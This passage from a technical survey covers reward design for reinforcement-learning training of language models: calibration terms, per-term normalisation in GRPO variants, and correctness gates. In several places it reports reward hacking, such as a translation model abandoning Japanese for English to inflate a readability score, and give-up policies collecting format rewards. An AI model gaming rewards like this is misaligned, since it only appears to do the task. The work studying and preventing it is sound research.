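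The inequality at zero guarantees the third property. The slope of $W$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. As confidence rises, $f$ never decreases and $g$ never increases, so the gap is smallest at zero confidence and a designer needs to check only that point. For a Brier term of weight $k$, the gap is $1 - k + 2kq$, which equals $1-k$ at zero, so the scheme is safe exactly when $k \le 1$.

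For these smooth schemes, the two theorems impose the same condition, because $f(p) - g(p)$ equals $\lambda - (S(p,1) - S(p,0))$, and any variation in the bonus can count as part of the scoring rule. But the version by Tan and colleagues makes clear that a scheme can have unbounded penalties and still be safe. In a scheme they take from Wu and colleagues, a right answer earns $q$ and a wrong one earns $q + \ln(1-q)$. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but the gap between the two rewards is $-\ln(1-q)$, which is never negative. The ordinary log score is dangerous because it penalizes unconfident right answers, which this scheme does not do.

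Tan and colleagues also show that every non-hackable scheme can be built from a family of quizzes. In a quiz with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3, and answering pays off only for someone at least 75% sure. A model that states confidence $q$ in effect enters all the quizzes with thresholds below $q$ and abstains from the others. If $w(t)$ is the weight of each quiz, its rewards are

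$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Equal weights give the scheme from Wu and colleagues, and weights of $2(1-t)$ give correctness plus Brier. All other non-hackable schemes have the same form, except that they may add constants to $f$ and $g$, as long as the constant for a right answer is at least as large as the constant for a wrong one.

Sometimes a designer wants a model to abstain when its chance of being right, $p$, is low, for instance where a wrong guess could spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues build such a reward by subtracting $f(t)$ from the reward for right answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones. They describe $t$ as the confidence below which abstaining becomes better, but $t$ is the curve's turning point, which again differs from its break-even point. If the base reward is correctness plus Brier, and an abstention counts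 as a wrong answer with zero confidence, an honest attempt earns $(p-t)^2$ and an abstention earns $t^2$. With $t = 20\%$, attempting earns more than abstaining only when $p$ is above 40%. To make a model abstain below 20%, the designer would have to set $t$ at 10%.

### The flat point at zero confidence

Both theorems compare policies that already report their confidence honestly. During training, a policy's success rate and its stated confidence can change separately, and the theorems do not determine whether small changes lead to the optimum.

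Under correctness plus Brier, a model that is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $q$ on every attempt at a question has the expected reward

$$E(p, q) = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2.$$

Tan and colleagues give this formula in an appendix. The analysis of it below is a fresh calculation that neither they nor Damani and colleagues provide. It assumes that every output is well-formed, that the stated confidence is the same whether an attempt is right or wrong, and that $p$ and $q$ can vary independently. The slopes are

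$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial p} = 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial q} = 2(p - q).$$

At $p = q = 0$, both slopes are zero. The first is zero at any success rate when the stated confidence is zero because, as in the worked example, a right answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* warns that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the training data, but does not calculate the slopes. In terms of the quizzes, a model that states zero confidence has entered none of them, so its answer does not affect its reward.

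The give-up policy is still not a local optimum. If the success rate and the confidence both rise to 1%, the reward rises to 0.0001, and smaller equal increases also raise it, but by less. The give-up policy is a saddle point because raising confidence alone to $q$ lowers the reward by $q^2$, raising success alone changes nothing, and raising both increases the reward if the confidence stays below twice the success rate. A policy that moves from 0% to 1% success but states 10% confidence earns $0.002 - 0.01 = -0.008$, less than it would by giving up.

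Suppose a GRPO group contains eight well-formed answers, all with confidence zero, and two are right. All eight earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from this group.

The policy can still recover if it sometimes states a higher confidence. At a success rate of 25% and a confidence of zero, the reward's slope with respect to confidence is 0.5, so training raises confidence first, and right answers then begin to earn more than wrong ones. This signal is much weaker when success is rare. At a success rate of 1% and a confidence of zero, the slope with respect to confidence is 0.02. Even after confidence reaches 1%, the slope with respect to success rate is 0.02, compared with 1 when only correctness is rewarded.

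A rough estimate of the delay assumes exact gradients and a softmax over right and wrong answers, as in the earlier two-outcome example, and a stated confidence that always matches the current success rate. Rising from 1% to 50% success then takes about 110 units of time with the correctness reward alone and about 2,600 with correctness plus Brier, in the same units as before. Halving the initial success rate roughly doubles the time with correctness alone and quadruples it with Brier added, as in the earlier give-up calculation.

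The delay is shorter for a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Murphy's decomposition shows by how much. For a model with accuracy $m$, the average reward under correctness plus Brier is

$$m - \big(\text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + m(1-m)\big) = m^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{reliability}.$$

Resolution reaches its maximum, $m(1-m)$, when a model states confidence 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. The model then earns $m$ in total, which at 1% accuracy is 0.01, a hundred times what it would earn by stating 1% confidence on every answer. A single right answer at confidence 1 also stands out in a group of wrong answers at confidence 0, since it earns 1 and they earn 0. The flat point is a serious obstacle mainly for a model that rarely succeeds and whose stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

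A smaller Brier weight removes the flatness. For a general weight $k$, the expected reward and its slope in the success rate are

$$E = (1-k)\,p + 2k\,pq - k\,q^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial p} = 1 - k + 2kq.$$

At zero confidence the slope is now $1-k$, the same as the reward gap between right and wrong answers in the theorem by Tan and colleagues. Their condition allows a gap of zero, which is what correctness plus Brier with equal weights gives. With $k = 1/2$, the rise from 1% to 50% success in the calculation above takes about 200 units instead of 2,600. *The Confidence Dichotomy* uses $k = 1/3$ in one of its rewards, which makes the gap $2/3$. It also proposes a margin-separated reward with a gap of 1.

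Lowering the Brier weight $k$ weakens the incentive for honest confidence. The slope of the expected reward with respect to confidence becomes $2k(p-q)$, so halving $k$ halves the reward for correcting a miscalibrated confidence. The best confidence is still the honest one for any positive $k$.

Another option is to keep the reward gap between right and wrong answers at zero when confidence is zero, but make it grow quickly as confidence rises. Tan and colleagues compare several strictly non-hackable schemes that differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence, though they do not discuss the missing gap at zero confidence. At 1% confidence, their formulas give a right answer 0.01 more reward than a wrong one under the scheme from Wu and colleagues, 0.02 more under correctness plus Brier, and 0.41 more under Overconfidence-1000. That last scheme is close to a plain correctness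 reward, and it penalizes overconfidence less than the same amount of underconfidence.

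## How normalisation changes the weight of each term

The conditions on the Brier weight assume that training applies the weights the designer set. In group-based training, a term's influence also depends on how much its score varies within a group of rollouts. A term with a small weight but widely varying scores can therefore affect the updates much more than a heavily weighted term whose scores hardly vary.

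### Spread as a hidden weight

Take a reward with two terms, $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. Within a group, let $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of term $k$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the weighted total. GRPO subtracts the mean total and divides by $\sigma$, so a rollout's advantage is

$$A = \frac{w_1(r_1 - m_1) + w_2(r_2 - m_2)}{\sigma} = \frac{w_1\sigma_1}{\sigma}\,z_1 + \frac{w_2\sigma_2}{\sigma}\,z_2,$$

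where $z_k = (r_k - m_k)/\sigma_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout beats the group on term $k$. The two $z$ values have the same spread by construction, so the terms influence the update in the ratio $w_1\sigma_1 : w_2\sigma_2$.

Suppose a reward adds 1 point for a right answer to a style score from 1 to 5, both with weight 1.

| Rollout | Correctness | Style | Total | Advantage |
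|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clumsy | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, passable | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.23 |
| Wrong, passable | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.23 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 5 | 5 | +1.61 |

Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.43 and style one of 1.41, so style has 3.3 times the influence. The update makes the only right answer less likely. The designer would have to lower the style weight to about 0.31 to give the terms equal influence in this group. The right answer would then get an advantage of $+0.52$, but the polished wrong one would still get more, $+1.38$.

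Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general relation for any number of terms and very large groups. With the weights folded into the scores, the correlation between term $k$ and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}.$$

When the reward terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between term $k$ and the advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the term and $\sigma$ is that of the total reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

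This imbalance arises when the raw scores are added together. GRPO's division by the spread does not cause it, because the division scales both terms by the same number. Ichihara and colleagues get the same correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves the division out. The division does change the balance between groups, which is why even a tiny format weight had its full effect on problems the model could not solve.

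The hidden weights also shift during training. With a plain sum, an easy term loses influence as the policy masters it, because a pass-or-fail term that succeeds with frequency $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. When format succeeds half the time and correctness 2% of the time, format has about 3.6 times the influence of correctness. Once format reaches 98% and correctness 30%, correctness has about 3.3 times the influence of format.

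### The same advantage for different outcomes

Adding the scores also hides which term each point came from. For example, four rollouts might each be scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. One is correct and well-formed, one is correct but malformed, and two are wrong but well-formed. Their totals are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so GRPO gives them advantages of $+1.73$, $-0.58$, $-0.58$ and $-0.58$. The update therefore discourages the correct but malformed rollout as much as each of the wrong but well-formed ones.

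In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate a related loss of information with two rollouts and two checks. When one rollout fails both checks, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other rollout passes one check or both. Six combinations of totals are possible, but GRPO produces only two different sets of advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that passing both checks should produce a stronger update than passing one.

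The malformed right answer and the well-formed wrong one tie because the weights are equal, so a designer can break the tie by giving format a weight of 0.5. But changing the weights can't solve the two-rollout problem, because GRPO rescales any difference between two totals to the same size.

### Giving every term the same spread

The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, standardises each term within the group before adding them:

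$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_k - m_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

For $K$ unrelated terms, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

The first test used a bandit with 50 actions and three rewards. All three rewards favoured the same actions on average, but their random noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. The noisiest reward had the most influence in this test, which shows that a reward with a wide spread does not necessarily provide a useful signal.

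Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with separate scores for accuracy and how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability score varied more. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. It rewrote a sentence about technology and working from home in simple English, which earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO translated the sentence into Japanese and earned 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

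The table shows Llama's results across the test set. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the judge, a larger model called GPT-4o-mini, chose the output over the untrained model's.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The sum of the two scores rose from 1.32 to 1.50 under GRPO but only to 1.35 under MO-GRPO. GRPO was better at maximising the reward as written, which was high for English output. MO-GRPO therefore helped by changing the objective rather than by optimising the original one better.

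Correcting the reward directly worked almost as well. With Chinese as the target language in the same experiment, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred the outputs to the untrained model's in 71.5% and 74.0% of comparisons, respectively. Setting each term's mean and spread in advance, from older translation data, also prevented the failure in Japanese. Using a sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing the scale for every group.

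The instruction-following test is less encouraging. It combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO avoided this reward hacking, but training left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two equally important terms conflict.

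### GDPO

GDPO begins with the same step as MO-GRPO and adds another. It standardises each term within the group, takes a weighted sum, and then standardises the result over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A = \frac{A' - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \epsilon}, \qquad A' = \sum_k w_k z_k,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add terms. Without it, Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge.

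GDPO preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. In the two-rollout example, before the batch step, it gives the rollout that passes both checks twice the advantage of one that passes a single check. Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on the first check and 0, 0, 1 on the second. This is wrong, because the two standardised terms are exact opposites and cancel in the sum.

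The tool-calling experiments trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,000 examples, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. The reported results are averages over five runs of each method, measured on a public benchmark of function calls.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
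| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training with either method, and GDPO added a few points. Liu and colleagues attribute the complete format failure in the third row to unstable training. The hidden weights may be a more specific cause, though nobody has tested this on these runs. Correctness can vary six times as widely as format, so without the division, groups in which only format varies produce comparatively small updates.

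The mathematics experiments combine a correctness reward with an easy length reward, which gives 1 point to any response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition problems. On the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to decline and its longest responses grew sharply, which Liu and colleagues call a partial training collapse. GDPO kept improving until the end of the run.

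On AIME problems, the accuracy of all three models fell below its starting level:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

The untrained models exceeded 4,000 tokens on 71% to 92% of their AIME responses, and the GDPO models did so on at most 6.5%, so much shorter answers may justify some loss of accuracy. But under GDPO the policy still learned the easy term first at the expense of the hard one, though with less damage.

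### Making the length reward conditional

Lowering the weight of the length term did not reliably protect correctness either. When Liu and colleagues cut the length weight on DeepSeek-R1-7B from 1 to 0.75, then 0.5, the share of over-long AIME responses moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation explains part of this, because it cancels the length weight on any problem where the rollouts are all right or all wrong. GDPO keeps the weight in those groups, so under GDPO the length limit was probably easy to satisfy at any of the larger weights.

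When only correct responses received the length reward, the early drop in correctness became much smaller, and AIME accuracy improved with both methods.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
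| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the length reward conditional gained about 3 points with GRPO and 5 with GDPO. Changing the normalisation from GRPO to GDPO gained about 3 points with the ordinary reward and 4 with the conditional one. The two changes contributed similar amounts here, and only the combination beat the untrained model. With GRPO, the conditional reward lowered accuracy on two easier benchmarks by about a point. The conditional reward also made the effect of the weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered its weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long responses rose steadily.

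In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues used the conditional length reward throughout. When the reward included only pass rate and length, GDPO's pass rate was 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long responses.

GDPO has a mixed record outside the paper that introduced it. Liang and colleagues compared it with GRPO on two sets of science questions, using three small models and rewards that included format. Accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point, and neither method was consistently better. Verma's book has a chapter titled "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", but all the book's runs used one or a few GPUs. The failure is therefore a warning for small projects, not evidence that the method fails in general.

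### When separate normalisation enlarges a mastered term

Standardising a pass-or-fail term sets the gap between passing and failing to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that passes. The gap is 2 when half the rollouts pass and about 4.1 when one in 16 passes, so a rare right answer gets a strong push. But it is also 4.1 when 15 in 16 pass. Separate normalisation cannot distinguish a rare success at a hard task from a rare slip at an easy one, and it amplifies both.

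In the earlier group of four, malformed output is rarer than a wrong answer. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the right, well-formed rollout $+1.58$, the two wrong, well-formed ones $-0.42$ each, and the right but malformed one $-0.73$. GRPO scored the malformed right answer the same as the wrong answers, but GDPO ranks it below them. With the plain sum, the influence of format would have faded as the policy learned it, and separate normalisation removes that safeguard.

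Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this by shrinking the weight of a term as its average score approaches the maximum. Let $s_k$ be the batch average of term $k$ as a fraction of its range. Their method, SA-MRPO, replaces the weight $w_k$ with

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is GDPO, and larger values shift more weight to the terms with more room to improve. If 95% of rollouts in the whole batch are well-formed and 50% are correct, then $\gamma = 1$ gives format a weight of 0.05 and correctness a weight of 0.5. In the group of four, the malformed correct answer then gets $0.5 - 0.05 \times 1.73 \approx +0.41$, and each wrong answer gets about $-0.47$.

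They also prove exactly when such a reversal happens. Consider a rollout on which a nearly mastered term and a less mastered one pull in opposite directions, and the nearly mastered term prevails under GDPO. If its weighted pull is $\chi$ times as strong, and the terms have headroom $b_1 = 1 - s_1$ and $b_2 = 1 - s_2$, with $b_1 < b_2$, the advantage changes sign at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}.$$

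For the malformed right answer, $\chi = 1.73$ and the headroom ratio is 10, so any $\gamma$ above about 0.24 makes its advantage positive.

In mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never on more than 1.7% of responses. Each of those configurations had only one training run. Another experiment, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used two or three runs per method and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. The untrained model scored 47.8% with responses of about 2,200 tokens. GDPO shortened responses to 487 tokens but scored 42.6%, while SA-MRPO scored 49.9% with 856 tokens. Another adaptive method, SAW, scored 47.4% at almost the same length as SA-MRPO, and the 2.5-point gap between them is about as large as the variation between runs. On code, SA-MRPO passed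 more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks.

The method assumes that a low score can be improved, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. If no policy could answer a third of the questions, correctness would keep a large weight after the model had learned everything it could. Reweighting also does not protect a term that the policy has already mastered, so performance on it can slip.

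### A calibration term can cancel correctness

Separate normalisation has a more serious consequence for the correctness and Brier rewards discussed earlier. Suppose every rollout in a group states the same confidence $q$, below 50%. A right answer then scores $1 - 2q$ less on calibration than a wrong one. The correctness reward has to outweigh this penalty, and it does in the plain sum with equal weights.

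Standardising each term removes the size of these differences and keeps only their direction. For any $q$ below 0.5, the standardised calibration scores are the negatives of the standardised correctness scores, so with equal weights the two sum to zero for every rollout, however many answers are right.

If five rollouts all state 20% confidence and one is right, the plain sum gives the right answer a reward of 1.36 and each wrong answer 0.96, so GRPO assigns advantages of $+2$ and $-0.5$. Under MO-GRPO or GDPO, all five advantages are zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even though its stated confidence matches its accuracy and one answer is right. Separate normalisation has this effect at every shared confidence below 50%, whereas the plain sum has it only at a shared confidence of zero.

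When confidence varies between rollouts, the cancellation is only partial. A designer can also avoid it by halving the weight on the standardised calibration term, which leaves a right answer with half its usual advantage. SA-MRPO would help too, because a model in this position has a high average calibration score and a low average correctness score. These conclusions follow from the formulas. The published tests of these methods used reward terms such as format, length and readability, so we don't know how much the effect matters in practice.

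### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

In automated theorem proving, a model writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks it. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, object to composite rewards in this setting because GRPO can discourage a proof that the checker has accepted. They prove that this must happen to at least one correct rollout whenever the correct rollouts have a lower average total reward than the whole group, because at least one of them must then fall below the group average.

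They also claim, mistakenly, that a right answer can have a negative advantage only when the right answers average less than the whole group. In the group of four with correctness and format, the two right answers average 1.5 and the whole group averages 1.25, but the malformed right answer scores 1, so its advantage is negative.

The exact condition comes from comparing a single rollout with the group. Let $\alpha$ be the reward for a right answer, $p$ the share of the group that is right, $b_i$ the auxiliary reward of a correct rollout and $\bar b$ the group's average auxiliary reward. The rollout earns $\alpha + b_i$ and the group averages $\alpha p + \bar b$, so its advantage is negative exactly when

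$$\bar b - b_i > \alpha(1 - p).$$

When right answers are rare, the auxiliary shortfall has to exceed almost the full reward for being right, and a larger $\alpha$ easily prevents that. When nearly every rollout is right, a small shortfall is enough. The designer may want this, because it teaches the model to prefer a concise proof to a rambling one.

GDEPO's remedy depends on the pass rate for each problem. Above a threshold, it uses GRPO to compare the rollouts on their auxiliary rewards alone. Below the threshold, correctness determines the sign of the advantage and the auxiliary rewards determine only its size. If $\hat S$ is a rollout's auxiliary reward, rescaled so that the worst in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, a correct proof gets an advantage of $\hat S$ and an incorrect one gets $-(1-\hat S)$. A correct proof with the worst auxiliary reward in the group therefore gets an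 advantage of zero, although Yan and colleagues say that every correct proof receives a positive signal.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter prover in three ways, with auxiliary rewards for brevity and lack of repetition, and averaged each result over 10 runs.

| Training | MiniF2F pass rate | PutnamBench problems solved | Average tokens, MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8% | 27 | 9,641 |
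| Summed rewards | 83.2% | 24 | 7,903 |
| Sign from correctness | 85.3% | 31 | 9,008 |

Adding the auxiliary rewards in the ordinary way shortened the proofs, but fewer of them were correct. Taking the sign from correctness avoided that loss and still shortened the proofs somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because this version trained on data with 30% hard problems, while the other two trained on data with 20%. Yan and colleagues chose the share that worked best for each version.

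### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that any method that merges the terms before the update leaves them competing for the same change in the weights, and they include GDPO in that criticism. Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when it generates text. It also trains one negative policy to imitate responses that do badly on any of the rewards. At each step, the model adds up the logits for the next token:

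$$z^* = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

where $z_k^+$ comes from the policy for reward $k$ and $z^-$ from the negative policy. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the negative policy and has nothing to do with the exponent in SA-MRPO.

The formula comes from a standard result. If a policy maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\mu$, its optimal probabilities are proportional to $\mu \exp(\eta R)$, where $\eta$ sets how far it may drift. When $R$ is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product with one factor per reward, and taking logarithms gives the sum above. A user can therefore change the weights after training. The weights still affect training to some degree, because the combined policy generates the rollouts that each separate policy learns from.

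Running $N + 1$ full models would take a lot of computing resources, so PRISM uses one network and gives each policy its own short learned prefix. The policies run in parallel, but memory and computation still grow in proportion to $N + 1$. Interference between skills that share weights may shrink but not disappear, because the positive policies all update the same network.

On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 6.3% of GPQA answers were both right and well-formed after GRPO, 8.7% after GDPO and 28.4% after PRISM. Most of PRISM's gain over GDPO came from format. PRISM produced well-formed answers 81.3% of the time and GDPO 26.3%, while accuracy regardless of format was 33.0% for PRISM and 28.4% for GDPO. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, all three methods lowered GPQA accuracy, from 33.9% to 31.9% with PRISM and to 29.9% with both GRPO and GDPO.

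Liang and colleagues also report an overall lead of 8.0 points over the best alternative on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That figure depends on a GPQA average of 58.45, but the three scores being averaged have a mean of 47.6, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. On GPQA accuracy, PRISM scored 29.2% with that model and GDPO scored 29.0%.

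## Auxiliary terms that pay only when the answer is right

In the GDPO experiments, giving the length reward only to correct responses helped accuracy about as much as changing the normalisation did. This kind of rule is a correctness gate, which gives auxiliary rewards only when the answer is right, or to the degree that it is right. Other methods can also stop a policy from collecting only the easy rewards, and they differ in how much reward the policy gets for giving up on the task.

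### What each rule pays for giving up

Suppose an agent can earn 1 point for a right answer, up to 1 point for format and up to 1 point for making few tool calls. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $u$ be the sum of the two auxiliary scores. A policy that gives up and returns a well-formatted non-answer without calling any tools has $u = 2$, so it earns 2 of a possible 3 points under the plain sum $a + u$.

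A hard gate multiplies everything by correctness:

$$R = a\,(1 + u).$$

Every wrong answer now earns 0, however tidy it is. A smooth gate uses a graded measure of answer quality, $F$, between 0 and 1:

$$R = F + g(F)\,u, \qquad g(0) = 0,$$

where $g$ rises with $F$. A worthless answer again earns 0, but a partly right one gets some of its auxiliary reward.

A strict priority order lets wrong answers keep their auxiliary reward, but makes a right answer worth more than all the auxiliary terms together:

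$$R = \lambda a + u, \qquad \lambda > \max u.$$

Capped partial credit gives a wrong answer something for the quality of the attempt, $s$, up to a ceiling $\kappa$ below the value of a right answer:

$$R = a + (1 - a)\,\kappa s, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1, \quad \kappa < 1.$$

The table uses $\lambda = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Its smooth gate is $g(F) = F/(1 + e^{-F})$, as in a search agent discussed below.

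| Rule | Give-up policy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Smooth gate | 0 | 1 to 2.46 |
| Strict priority order | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Capped partial credit | 0 if $s$ measures progress, 0.5 if it measures tidiness | 1 |

A strict priority order ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it can still favour giving up, because the expected reward for an attempt depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and needs enough tool calls to lower $u$ to 1.5. Under the priority order, the attempt earns $0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8$ on average, less than the 2 points for giving up. Under the hard gate, it earns $0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.25$ on average, and giving up earns nothing. If auxiliary scores are non-negative, the gate favours the attempt at any success rate above zero.

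*SlimSearcher* (2026) uses a hard gate to train agents that search the web. A wrong answer sets the whole reward to zero, so short, invented answers earn nothing. The reward for a right answer is scaled by a multiplier between 0 and 1, which compares the rollout's tool use with the lowest in the batch. A right answer that required very heavy tool use can therefore earn almost as little as a wrong one. An efficiency bonus added only to the reward for right answers would keep a fixed margin between them.

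*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a graded gate and rewards searching instead of penalising it. A language model grades the answer on five levels, from incorrect to fully correct, and the bonus for $N$ tool calls is

$$\min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}},$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the grade. A wrong answer gets no bonus, and 30 calls earn the maximum. The gate does not stop a policy from adding useless searches to an answer that is already right, since going from 5 calls to 30 raises the bonus from 2.5% to 15% of the answer's reward.

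Gates can also form a chain. *MATCH* (2026) trains models to call tools and checks the arguments of a call only if the model chose the right tool. If the rewards were simply added together, plausible arguments for the wrong tool would still earn points, which the paper calls credit leakage. Correct formatting earns a small separate reward.

### Partial credit with a ceiling

In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) train models to analyse a mathematical problem, plan a solution and then carry it out. A right answer receives a reward of 1. A wrong answer receives between 0 and 0.5, depending on how close a fixed language model rates the solution path to a correct one. Correct structure adds 0.3, a plan that follows the analysis adds up to 0.1, and doing the calculation in the analysis subtracts up to 0.4.

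A well-formed non-answer with the lowest rating therefore earns 0.3, or 0.4 if its empty plan matches its empty analysis, out of a maximum of 1.4. The ceiling separates right answers from wrong ones only within the outcome term. In total reward, the best wrong answer earns $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9$, the same as a right, well-formed answer whose plan ignores the analysis and whose analysis incurs the full penalty.

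These auxiliary terms have no gate. Wang and Zhang started with the outcome and format terms, added the other two one at a time, and reported improvement at every step across four models and five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B with majority voting over 16 samples solved 14 of 30 problems without the two extra terms and 19 with them. On MATH-500, the same model improved from 93.4% to 97.2%. The easy terms had little chance to dominate the summed reward because the models could already solve many of the problems, had learned the required structure by imitation beforehand, and could gain at most 0.1 from the added terms.

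The effect of partial credit itself is less clear. Qwen3-4B did worse with only partial-credit and format rewards than with ordinary right-or-wrong GRPO, which solved 18 of the AIME problems. Llama-3.1-8B did better with them on MATH-500, scoring 63.8% compared with 59.6%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of partial credit, because the two versions of each model had also learned from different worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

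*SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether sources support a claim. An output with every field filled in but all of them wrong earns a reward of 0.10 to 0.25. Perfect reasoning with the wrong verdict earns 0.55 to 0.70, and a perfect output earns 1.00 to 1.28, so a policy that fills the fields with nonsense gets at most a fifth of the maximum.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes tool calls only above a budget that depends on the task's complexity, so an agent that makes no calls gains nothing over one that makes a sensible number. A separate term scores whether the agent completed the required steps. Removing either the tool-call penalty or the bonus for choosing the right tools lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about 9 points.

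### Shaping rewards that cancel

Gates and ceilings control how much an auxiliary term can pay. Potential-based shaping pays the policy along the way but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, consider adding a reward $F(s, s')$ whenever an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same if

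$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment.

The reason is a cancellation. Over a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, with each payment discounted back to the start, the shaping rewards add up to

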